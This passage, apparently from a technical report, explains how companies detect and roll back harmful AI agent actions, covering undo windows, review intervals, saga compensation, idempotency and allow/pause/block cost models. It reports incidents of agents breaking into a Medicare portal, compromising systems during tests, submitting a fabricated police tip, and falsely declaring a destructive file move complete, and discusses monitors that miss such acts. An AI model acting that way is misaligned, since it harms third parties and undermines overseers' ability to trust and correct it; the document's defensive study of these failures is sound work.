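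Other people may edit the original files while the agent's changes wait. *Aegis OS* (2026), a different system from the guard Aegis, gives each agent its own copy of the project and saves the starting version so it can merge the two sets of changes. *Sandlock* (2026) lets its user keep the captured changes after the run and decide on them later.

### When the agent needs a real answer

An agent that gets a placeholder has to continue without the information in the real reply. If the support agent mistypes a customer's address, the mail server would normally report an error. If the email is queued, the error arrives only after release, when the agent may already have finished the task.

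Some tasks can't continue without the real effect. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of an agent that negotiates for a user and can't find out how the other side reacts to an offer without sending it.

Some services offer an alternative to holding an effect back. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a trip budget of 1,500 euros that books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the airline and the hotel offer price quotes or reservations that expire, the agent can add up the real prices before it buys anything. Holding back the flight purchase would be worse, because the price might rise or someone else might take the seat.

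Letting reversible effects run immediately avoids placeholders, but outsiders can see those effects and act on them before the task is finished. For instance, a supplier might order materials after receiving an offer, and withdrawing the offer won't cancel that order. An effect that others are likely to act on may therefore be worth holding back even when the company can reverse it.

Releasing several irreversible effects is also risky, because the first may succeed and the second fail. Suppose the shop treats refunds as irreversible and holds back both a refund and the email announcing it. Atomix releases them in the order in which the agent requested them. If the refund came first and the payment provider refuses it, Atomix retries, then stops without sending the email. If the email came first, the customer would already have it. Mohammadi and colleagues agree with Trofimov and Novikov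 that no runtime can solve this by itself. The services would have to support a two-step procedure in which each one first guarantees that it can complete its part.

### Every tool needs the right label

Atomix relies on the adapter's declarations without checking them. If a developer labels the email tool as reversible, Atomix sends the message at once, which is how 300 of the 500 emails were sent. In a separate test with 200 trials, a wrong class leaked 17 irreversible effects, so the size of the risk depends on the workflow. Naming too many records only makes other work wait longer, but naming too few led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials.

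Developers can't get these labels reliably from the tools. The Model Context Protocol has no field for whether the runtime can delay an effect or how to compensate for it, and many servers don't fill in the fields that do exist. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools and found that 26% declared nothing. That share rises to 47% without one publisher, which supplied nearly half the tools and filled in every field. In a random sample of servers, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no declarations for 58.8% of 2,766 tools.

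A company that wants to hold effects back will therefore have to label most of its tools itself. Until then, it can treat every unlabelled tool that changes something as irreversible. This prevents early release, but the agent has to work with more placeholders, and some tasks will stall.

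## Noticing a bad action after it has run

If a guard misclassifies a harmful action as harmless, the action runs, and a rollback can begin only once someone notices the damage. By then it may be too late, because many systems let users reverse an action only for a limited time, called the undo window.

If the shop's website agent deletes a Railway volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the shop can restore the data until 6 p.m. on Sunday, because Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. A developer who notices the loss at 9 a.m. on Monday is 15 hours too late.

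If the affected system belongs to someone else, the company running the agent also has to tell the owner. An undo succeeds only if

d + n + r ≤ W,

where d is the time from the action to its detection, n is the time it then takes to notify whoever can reverse it, r is the time that person needs to act, and W is the undo window. Better monitoring shortens d, but n depends mostly on how quickly people decide to tell the owner and whether the message reaches the right person.

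### Comparing the result with the request

The most direct check is to compare the system's state before and after an action and see whether the change matches what the user asked for. In the shop, the check could read the payment provider's records after each refund. If the customer was owed 40 euros and the records show 80, the refund ran twice. If they show no refund, it failed. A guard that reads only the proposed call can't detect either problem, because the call was correct.

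An agent's own version of this check may be too narrow. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new subfolder:

1. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent believed it had worked.
2. The agent moved each file to the folder that didn't exist, which destroyed the files one by one.
3. It listed the contents of the old folder, found nothing there, and declared this stage of the work complete.

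A successful move and a deletion both leave the source folder empty. Counting the files at the destination would have revealed the loss. Instead, the user noticed it and asked the agent to reverse the operation, which the agent couldn't do. Vanlightly concludes that an agent that is wrong about the state of the system may be a poor choice to repair it. The same reasoning applies to detection, so a separate program or a person should check the result.

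Comparing a system's state before and after an agent's action reveals changes only in the systems that are checked. A check on payment records won't find an email that went to the wrong address. The comparison also needs a record of the earlier state, and it has to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. If a customer places an order between the two readings, the order shows up as a difference too.

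### Reviewing the whole sequence

A guard that checks a call before it runs has access only to what the agent has done so far. A review after the task also covers what came next, so it can connect a routine-looking read with an email the agent sent three calls later.

The agent's final answer can't replace such a review because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a reviewer can't tell from a correct answer whether the tool calls behind it were justified. They also distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it, since a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. To find out why the support agent refunded 4,000 euros, a reviewer would need a record that links the refund to the memory entry or tool result that led to it. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tested the whole chain from source to action, and few of the systems they surveyed report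 keeping records that would reveal tampering.

Claude Code's auto mode has two checks of this general kind. The first scans the result of a tool call before the agent reads it, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. This can prevent a bad next action, but it doesn't assess whether the call that just ran did any damage.

In the second check, the judge reviews a helper agent's actions after the helper finishes, and can only add a warning to the helper's results. Anthropic chose this over discarding the results, but neither option undoes the helper's actions.

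Suppose a helper in the shop follows instructions planted on a supplier's page and emails the customer list to a stranger. The warning may keep the main agent from trusting the helper's report, but the stranger still has the list. The warning goes to the main agent, not directly to a person, so even a reversible change, such as an edited record, stays in place unless that agent undoes it or tells the user.

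### Alerts from the affected system and reports by outsiders

The affected system may have information that the guard lacks. For example, the payment provider has the original charge on file and could alert the shop to a refund that exceeds it. Railway's email with a restoration link also works as an alert if an administrator reads it in time.

Outsiders can notice harm even when the action bypassed the guard and left no trace in the harness. A customer who gets someone else's order details can report it without knowing that an agent was involved. But outsiders report selectively. A customer will probably complain about a missing refund but may keep quiet about receiving 4,000 euros by mistake. Reports also tend to come late, because the harm has to reach outsiders first.

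### How often to review

If a company reviews its agent's actions at fixed intervals, it can estimate how many bad actions it will catch in time. Suppose bad actions happen at random moments, each review covers everything since the last one, and the reviewer recognizes a share c of the bad actions. With T as the interval between reviews, the share caught in time is

c × min(1, (W − n − r) / T),

or zero if notifying the owner and acting take longer than the window. The table assumes a perfect reviewer and an immediate response, so real results would be worse. The email and refund windows are invented for the shop, and the others are the providers' own periods.

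| Undo window | Alert after 30 seconds | Daily review | Weekly review | Found after 54 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email in the shop's outbox: 1 minute | In time | 0.07% in time | 0.01% in time | Too late |
| Refund that the payment provider hasn't yet sent: 2 hours | In time | 8% in time | 1% in time | Too late |
| Volume deleted on Railway: 48 hours | In time | All in time | 29% in time | Too late |
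| File deleted from Google's cloud storage: 7 days by default | In time | All in time | All in time, barely | Too late |
| Replit database history on one paid plan: 7 days | In time | All in time | All in time, barely | Too late |

The last column uses the longest time OpenAI could have taken to find its agent's break-in at an Australian Medicare portal. Only an automatic alert is fast enough to help much with emails and payments, so there is good reason to check them before they run or to delay them. For stored data, a company can lengthen the recovery window instead of reviewing more often. If it reviews its agents' actions once a month, it should keep deleted data for more than a month.

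Notification delays also reduce the time left to undo an action. If it takes 12 hours to reach the person who can restore a Railway volume, the share of deletions that a weekly review catches in time falls from 29% to 21%.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency by email that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or deleted data.

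Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents that the government released to parliament.

| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | By 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 days |
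| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a slow search is understandable. The size of the search is a weaker explanation for the delay of at least 29 days between documenting the incident and sending the email, since OpenAI already knew which portal was involved. It may have needed some of that time to investigate. Australia's prime minister complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

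The government was also slow to pass the message on. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff found the email in what they called a daily sweep. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Notifying a named contact might have saved a few days, but even an instant reply would not have shortened the first 83 days.

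Faster notice wouldn't have undone much, because Services Australia could delete the test file at any time and the data had already been read. But it would have let the agency repair the portal sooner. Someone else could have got in through the same flaw during those weeks, so the owner needs to know quickly even when nothing can be reversed.

### The Philadelphia tip: 81 days

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

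The model wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer. A reviewer with both the form and the page could have seen that the tip was made up, before or after it was sent. A judge that never receives tool results, like the one in auto mode, would have had only the form.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in both detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Detection took at most 81 days, since that period also includes the time taken to report it.

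The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The receiving system had therefore contained the damage without alerting anyone. If the tip had reached a detective, the detective would probably have spent time on it long before October. Anthropic could still have withdrawn the tip after that, but could not have recovered the detective's time.

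The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

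### How soon AI companies review their own agents

No AI company appears to publish how soon it routinely reviews its agents' actions. Disclosed incidents are the nearest substitute, but typical detection delays may be longer than the published ones, which leave out bad actions that nobody has noticed yet. Typical delays may also be shorter, because companies may catch many bad actions within minutes and never write about them.

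Anthropic's search for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests shows how a review can miss incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs that it believed had involved internet access and disclosed three incidents in July 2026.

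That review had missed a separate batch of records. A wider search found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organization's system (SecurityWeek, *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*). So the break-in went unnoticed for at least about six months, partly because Anthropic had first looked only where it expected to find internet access.

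The records could also mislead a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. An attack on a real company would then look like part of the exercise. Network logs would be better evidence that the target was real, because they record the addresses that the agent's programs contacted.

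The wider search covered 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in a million would have produced about 481 false alarms alongside the few real incidents. The same problem makes most of a judge's stops wrong, but here a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and doesn't interrupt the agent.

Anthropic has since tried to detect some of these actions before they take effect. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that now looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When it detects this behavior, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Automated monitors also search the records of recent internal tests for escapes and faulty setups. They found several faulty setups that models had used, but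 none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

This classifier might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because that model was supposed to be visiting real web pages, and it filled in an ordinary form. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

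## Rolling back: snapshots and compensating actions

If someone notices a bad action while the undo window is still open, the company can roll it back in two ways. It can restore a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the earlier state, or take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund for a charge. Rolling back an agent's task often requires both, because the task may change a database that keeps old versions and also call an outside service that doesn't.

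### The order of work

1. **Stop further calls.** Block the agent and its helpers, cancel any jobs they have scheduled, and end processes that are still running. A call already underway may still finish, so wait for it before taking stock.
2. **Establish what happened.** List the agent's effects from the log, then check each one in the system it changed. The agent's own account may be wrong.
3. **Choose restoration or compensation for each effect.** Restore the old state if a system kept it and nobody has changed the data since. Otherwise, look for a compensating action. Some effects will have neither.
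4. **Undo in reverse order of dependence.** If the agent created a customer account and then placed an order on it, cancel the order before deleting the account. Effects that don't depend on each other can go in any order.
5. **Verify.** Read the affected systems again. A successful reply to an undo request doesn't prove that the data is right.
6. **Report what remains.** List what nobody could undo, and what still needs a decision.

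### An illustration: 300 records and 300 emails

In a hypothetical case, a customer tells a shop's AI support agent that her postcode has changed. The agent applies the new postcode to 300 customers and emails all of them to confirm it. Somebody notices the mistake two hours later. By then, staff have corrected 12 of the records after customers phoned.

The shop blocks the agent and opens the log. For each record, the log contains the old postcode b and the postcode a that the agent wrote. A repair program reads the current postcode c and follows one rule:

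if c = a, write b; otherwise, leave the record for a person.

The current postcode matches the one the agent wrote in 288 records, so the program restores those. In the other 12, somebody has since entered a different one. Most of these are probably correct, but the program can't distinguish a correction from a second mistake. It should also compare and restore each postcode in a single database operation, so that nobody can edit the record in between.

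| Effect | Number | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Records that nobody has touched since | 288 | Restore the old postcode automatically |
| Records that staff have corrected | 12 | Have a person check each one |
| Emails | 300 | Send a correction, since no email can be recalled |

Restoring the whole database from a snapshot would have been simpler, but it would also have erased the 12 corrections and two hours of orders.

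The emails are an exception to the reverse order. The agent sent them last, but the correction should wait until the records are right, because it will tell customers which postcode the shop now has on file. The correction is another irreversible message to 300 people, so it should go through the guard like any other.

The agent's log doesn't record everything that followed from the mistake. The warehouse may have printed labels with the wrong postcode without any tool call from the agent, so somebody has to search the shipping system for parcels to those 300 customers.

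### Restoring recorded states: STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that repair failing cloud services without human help. The system has one agent to detect a failure, one to diagnose it, one to attempt a repair and one to undo the repair if it makes things worse. An attempt works like this:

1. The repair agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
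3. It compares the severity of the problem before and after.
4. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent goes back through the recorded states, newest first. Otherwise, the repair stays.

The severity of a state s is a weighted sum,

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service agreements and L the number of unhealthy machines. In one of the paper's examples, an update with a faulty program raises severity from 15 to 30. STRATUS undoes the update, which returns severity to 15.

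Undoing changes is fairly easy here because Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, accepts a description of the desired state and brings the system into line with it. To undo a change, STRATUS resubmits the old description of the affected part and leaves the rest alone. It rejects commands it can't undo, or changes them into ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

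STRATUS's success rate at fixing cloud failures was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The comparison covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. The STRATUS paper considers the ability to undo and retry a key reason, because the agent can try an ambitious repair without making the failure permanent.

The paper proves that STRATUS never leaves a system in a worse state than it found it, according to its severity measure, μ. The proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve for an application's own data and for interactions with outside services. The severity measure also limits what STRATUS can detect. Three hundred wrong postcodes would trigger no alert, so STRATUS would keep the change. The proof also covers only the state between repairs, and one of the example repairs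 shuts down every copy of a service before restarting it, which users would notice.

### Compensation and the saga

Compensation comes from database research. A long transaction could hold on to parts of a database and delay the shorter ones behind it. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. If a step fails, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the steps already completed.

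If T₁, T₂ and so on are the steps, and C₁, C₂ and so on are their compensating transactions, a saga that fails at the fourth step runs as

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁.

Atomix uses the same reverse order when it cancels the reservations for a failed trip.

*AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways in which this guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary database transaction. Other people can see the effects until the compensating action runs. Some effects, such as a sent email, have no compensating action. Compensation also produces an equivalent state rather than the original one, and the compensating action itself may be incorrect.

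### What to record before anything goes wrong

AtomicFaaS applies the saga idea to short programs that run on a cloud platform. It wasn't built for agents, but its log contains much of what an agent's harness would need. A small program called the interceptor handles each outgoing call:

1. It writes the request to a log that is stored outside the running program.
2. It forwards the request to the service.
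3. It adds the service's reply to the log. The reply may contain something the undo will need, such as a reservation number.

If the program fails, a separate component reads the log from the newest entry to the oldest. It looks up the undo call for each request in a catalog and fills it in with values from the request and the reply. If an undo call still fails after several attempts, AtomicFaaS reports it for a person to resolve.

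The interceptor has to log each call before forwarding it, because otherwise a crash could leave an effect with no record. A crash can still leave a record of a call that never took effect, but someone can check that.

The catalog sorts calls into three classes. Calls with a known undo run immediately. Emails and similar messages wait until the program has finished, much as in Atomix. All other calls also run immediately, but AtomicFaaS reports them if the program later fails. All of the platform's customers share one catalog, so developers don't have to write their own compensation code.

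Heisterberg and colleagues tested this on a trip-booking program with simulated services. They made each service fail in turn, either by having it refuse the call or by killing the program mid-call. AtomicFaaS left behind no effect that could be undone in any run. A handwritten saga could not take back the confirmation email, and when the team killed the program, the saga undid nothing because its undo code stopped with the program. An agent responsible for its own rollback would have the same problem if it crashed.

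Logging adds about 1 millisecond per call. It also uses computing power, and under heavy load the test machine handled 300 requests per second with AtomicFaaS and 500 without it.

An agent's harness would have to keep more records than AtomicFaaS does. AtomicFaaS rolls back only when a program crashes or returns an error, and it discards the log entries when the program succeeds. The agent that changed 300 postcodes succeeded at every step. To reverse a mistake like that, the shop has to keep its log for as long as anyone might want to undo an action. It also has to save each old postcode before the agent overwrites it, because the request and reply may not contain it.

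### Finding the undo call

A catalog covers only the services that somebody has added to it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for existing agent frameworks that looks for the undo call in three steps. It first checks a list from the agent's developer, then the tool's own description, where the tool's developer can add a label saying, for instance, that `cancel_flight` undoes `book_flight`. If neither gives an answer, RAC asks a language model to choose a tool. A model can also work out the inputs, such as which confirmation number to cancel.

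When a tool call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then tries an alternative tool. If nothing works, it undoes the agent's completed calls, starting with those that depend on others. It then adds a summary of what was undone to the agent's conversation.

If RAC finds no undo tool for a call, it treats the call as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification. It would be a serious one in the shop, because emails can't be undone and RAC would treat all 300 as harmless. AtomicFaaS's approach is safer because it reports any call that it can't undo.

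*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) plans the undo steps in advance by pairing each operation with a compensating one and keeping a graph of which operations depend on which. After a failure, the system uses the graph to decide what to undo and in what order. It also saves each operation's inputs and outputs, the model's reasons for it, and the conditions that link it to other operations.

A March 2025 test compared SagaLLM with four models working alone on four planning problems from REALM-Bench. In one problem, friends are driving to a wedding when an accident slows traffic near the airport. DeepSeek R1 produced a plan that had the driver leave for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A record kept outside the model can prevent this kind of mistake. But the SagaLLM paper presents worked examples instead of success rates, and the problems involve schedules, so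 the test had no real bookings or payments to reverse.

### How well RAC and SagaLLM recover

Perera and colleagues later compared RAC with SagaLLM. They couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to work and got no reply from its authors, so they tested a version they had repaired themselves. Unless noted otherwise, all the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and RAC relied on the model to choose the undo tools.

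The first test used the simulated customer service of τ²-bench. The table gives the share of successful tasks.

| Business | Agent without recovery software | SagaLLM, repaired | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Shop | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom company | 45% | 100% | 99% |

An agent could also succeed by declining a task, as long as it left no side effects, so the two systems differ more than they appear to. In the telecom tasks, RAC completed 99% of the work and SagaLLM only 2%.

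The second test added failures that the instructions didn't mention. In one task, a machine breaks down temporarily, and in another it breaks down permanently. In the third, the agent books flights for three people, the last booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. The team ran each task three times with each model.

| Method | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, of 9 | Successes with GPT-5.4, of 9 |
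|---|---|---|
| Agent without recovery software | 0 | 3 |
| The same agent, with instructions and examples for recovery | 3 | 6 |
| SagaLLM, repaired | 4 | 1 |
| RAC | 8 | 6 |

RAC was clearly ahead with the weaker model, but with GPT-5.4 it only tied with an agent that had good instructions. No method succeeded with GPT-5.4 on the group booking, the one task built around undoing earlier successes. Nine runs per method are too few for firm conclusions, as the team acknowledges. For one of the easier planning tasks, the paper reports that RAC succeeded in three out of three runs in one place and one out of three in another.

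For payments and customer data, a catalog or a developer's list of undo calls seems better than a model's guess, because the shop can test a listed call before it needs one.

### When a call times out

Suppose the agent requests a refund and gets no reply. The payment provider may have rejected the request, may have paid the refund but had its reply lost, or may still be processing it. A second request could pay the customer twice, and a compensating action could take back money the customer never received.

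Looking up the refund may not settle the question. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that "no refund found" can also mean that the records are behind or that the request is still in progress. They describe two features of a service that can make a retry safe:

- **An idempotency key.** This is a unique label that the harness sends with the request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the provider doesn't carry it out again. The protection ends when the key expires.
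- **A settlement limit.** The provider guarantees that a request takes effect within a certain time or not at all. If the limit is ten minutes and the records can be two minutes behind, a lookup after twelve minutes gives a reliable answer.

If a service offers neither, a person may have to handle the case. A compensating action can also time out, which raises the same questions.

Zhu and colleagues tested their approach on 37 simulated cases. Their software lists every state of the world that fits the evidence and permits an action only if it would be safe in all of them. They compared several ways of choosing among the permitted actions. Two sets of fixed rules, a method that looks one step ahead and a planner that looks up to six steps ahead each completed 28 cases safely. The planner's simulated fees were slightly lower than those of one of the rule sets (188 units against 192), but it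 took 9.5 seconds of computing time, compared with 0.14 seconds for that rule set.

Two small language models, given 29 cases each, had more trouble. With only the evidence, they completed 9 of the 58 runs and proposed 317 unsafe actions, all of which the safety check blocked. When they also received the planner's recommendation, they completed 30 runs. Fixed rules may therefore be enough for choosing the next step, at least if the alternative is a small model. However, the software had information about every possible delay and outcome in advance, which a real shop wouldn't have.

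### Why a reset agent can pay twice

Resetting an agent without also resetting the external systems it changed can make it repeat a payment. If the harness crashes after a 40-euro refund and restores the conversation to a point just before the refund, the agent may issue it again. This is a correctness fault, because the agent acts sensibly on outdated information.

Ordinary software avoids this by resending the identical request with the same idempotency key. An agent's second request can differ from its first because the model writes it anew, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains. If the harness derives the key from the text, "lamp lost in transit" and "parcel never arrived" produce different keys, and the provider pays twice.

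The remedy is to make the harness responsible for remembering payments:

1. The harness creates the key from facts that don't change, such as the order number, the item and the purpose of the payment. A genuine refund for another item then gets its own key.
2. It keeps the log of completed effects outside the agent's snapshot, so a reset can't erase it.
3. After a reset, it checks the log against the provider's records and tells the agent what has already happened.
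4. If the agent requests the same refund again, the harness returns the saved reply instead of sending the request.

Resetting the agent often doesn't solve the original problem. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to trace each error to its origin. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so the study can't show how often agents repeat payments.

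### When the undo fails

A compensating action can fail, for example because the cancellation deadline has passed or the service is down. When this happens, RAC records the error and informs the user, but its published pseudocode stops at the first failed undo, which would leave all the earlier effects in place.

If one step of a rollback fails, it would be better to continue with the steps that don't depend on it. For example, if a shop can't cancel an order, it should keep the customer account that the order belongs to, but it can still restore another customer's postcode.

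Rollback also needs a limit on attempts. In one extra trial, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits for the task with the permanently broken machine. SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions and used five million tokens (the units of text that models process) before it stopped.

### When several agents change the same data

Suppose the support agent enters a wrong address on an order, and a second agent books a courier to that address. If the shop corrects only the address, the courier still goes to the wrong place. If it restores everything to the state before the error, it may lose legitimate work the second agent did in the meantime.

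STRATUS avoids the problem by letting only one agent make changes at a time. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) also uses locks, so that agents take turns with shared data. It logs each action as complete or incomplete and keeps a graph of which actions depend on which. When an action fails, SAFEFLOW can undo or replan only the actions that depend on it. But locks don't prevent changes by people or programs that ignore them, such as an employee who edits the database directly.

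When several systems are involved, even finding one agent's changes may be hard. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier and passing it to every system the task touches. The company could then find that task's changes and reverse them without undoing another agent's work, by restoring old versions where they exist and using compensating actions elsewhere. This research proposal leaves open whether to undo a whole task, a single call or something in between.

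*DART* (2026) covers cases where one step was wrong but later steps produced results worth keeping. It concludes that the software needs both saved checkpoints and a rule for deciding which rollbacks are acceptable. Comparing the current value with the agent's value, as in the postcode example, is a simple rule of this kind. In a safety check covering five domains, DART approved no unsafe rollbacks.

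### How rare rollback is in research

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 of them, about 6%, had any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it.

The 27 cover three abilities: restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues report that the last is even rarer. The survey doesn't measure how common rollback is in commercial products. Many of the works were also about memory rather than actions, so there was no reason to include rollback in them.

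The survey also found that two benchmarks for agents that change data, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but don't score whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. Perera and colleagues had to add unexpected failures themselves to test recovery from them.

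## Choosing a response for each kind of action and testing it

Whoever sets up a guard has to decide in advance which calls run immediately, which wait for a person and which never run. One method is to estimate the average loss from each response and choose the response with the smallest. The comparison below illustrates this with invented figures.

### The cost of allowing, pausing and blocking

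Suppose the shop's agent proposes either a bulk edit to the customer database or an email to a business customer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Database edit | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the call is bad | 1% | 1% |
| H | Harm if a bad call stands | 20,000 euros | 20,000 euros |
| q | Chance that somebody notices in time to undo it | 90% | 0% |
| U | Cost of undoing it | 200 euros | – |
| r | Share of the harm that remains after the undo | 5% | – |
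| C | Cost of a review | 20 euros | 20 euros |
| m | Share of bad calls that the reviewer misses | 50% | 50% |
| V | Value of a good call | 500 euros | 500 or 50 euros |

A bad call that runs costs, on average,

L = q(U + rH) + (1 − q)H.

For the database edit, L is 0.9 × (200 + 1,000) + 0.1 × 20,000 = 3,080 euros. Nobody can recall the email, so its L is the full 20,000 euros. The three responses then cost:

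- Allow: pL
- Pause: C + pmL
- Block: (1 − p)V

| Action | Allow | Pause | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database edit | 30.80 | 35.40 | 495 | Allow, and rely on rollback |
| Email worth 500 euros | 200 | 120 | 495 | Pause |
| Email worth 50 euros | 200 | 120 | 49.50 | Block |

Most of the edit's L comes from the 10% of bad edits that nobody notices in time. The shop would gain more from better detection than from a cheaper restore. Raising q from 90% to 95% would cut L to 2,140 euros, while even a free restore would cut it only to 2,900.

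The formulas don't account for an agent finding another way to finish the task after a block, which it may do, so blocking often costs less than they estimate. They also leave out that reviewers reject some good calls. If reviewers reject one in ten good calls, pausing the more valuable email costs 49.50 euros more, but it is still cheaper than allowing the email.

### A weaker reviewer

Pausing is cheaper than allowing only if

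m < 1 − C/(pL).

That limit is 35% for the database edit and 90% for the email.

| Share of bad calls missed | Pausing the edit (allowing costs 30.80) | Pausing the email (allowing costs 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.16 | 60 |
| 50% | 35.40 | 120 |
| 86.4%, as in Anthropic's test of 1,053 people | 46.61 | 192.80 |
| 95%, as late in those sessions | 49.26 | 210 |

If the reviewer is excellent, the shop should pause even the edit. If the reviewer is tired and catches almost nothing, pausing the email costs more than sending it unchecked, because the shop still pays for the review. The shop should then find a better check, or block the email if it doesn't need to send it.

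*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for data that software reads from financial documents. Review is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds the error rate after review plus the ratio of review cost to loss. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every field, because a wrong amount and a wrong postcode cause different losses.

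### Using the guard's suspicion

A guard's score can replace the general 1% with an estimate of p for the particular call. With the original reviewer, allowing the database edit is cheapest up to a p of 1.3%, pausing it is cheapest from there to about 23.5%, and blocking it is cheapest above that. For the email worth 500 euros, the two limits are 0.2% and 4.6%. If one in six of the calls that a judge flags (about 17%) is actually bad, the shop should pause a flagged edit for a person to review and block a flagged email.

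*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule of this kind in simulation. For each possible response to a call, the software multiplies the chance of failure by the severity of the consequence and by the share of failures that would remain after the response. It then adds a penalty for the response itself and picks the response with the lowest total. The available responses depend on whether the action is reversible. The software can try a reversible change in a sandbox, and it reserves human approval for serious irreversible actions.

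Each simulated task had 20 actions. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one seriously harmful failure when every method used the same amount of computation.

| Method | Tasks with serious harm | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Rank calls by chance of failure alone | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, limited to automatic verification | 15.53% | 0% |
| Rank calls by chance of failure times consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% |

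Most of CASEL's improvement comes from matching the response to how reversible the action is. The last method prevented slightly more harm with a simpler rule, so the full cost comparison mainly reduced the number of approvals needed. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving each task a risk budget, but this raised the share of harmful tasks to 11.82% because low-risk actions late in the task went to review once the budget ran out.

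The simulation used assumed values for how well each response works, and approval by a person left only 4% of failures in place. A company therefore can't learn from the results how the methods would compare with reviewers like Anthropic's testers.

### Where the averages mislead

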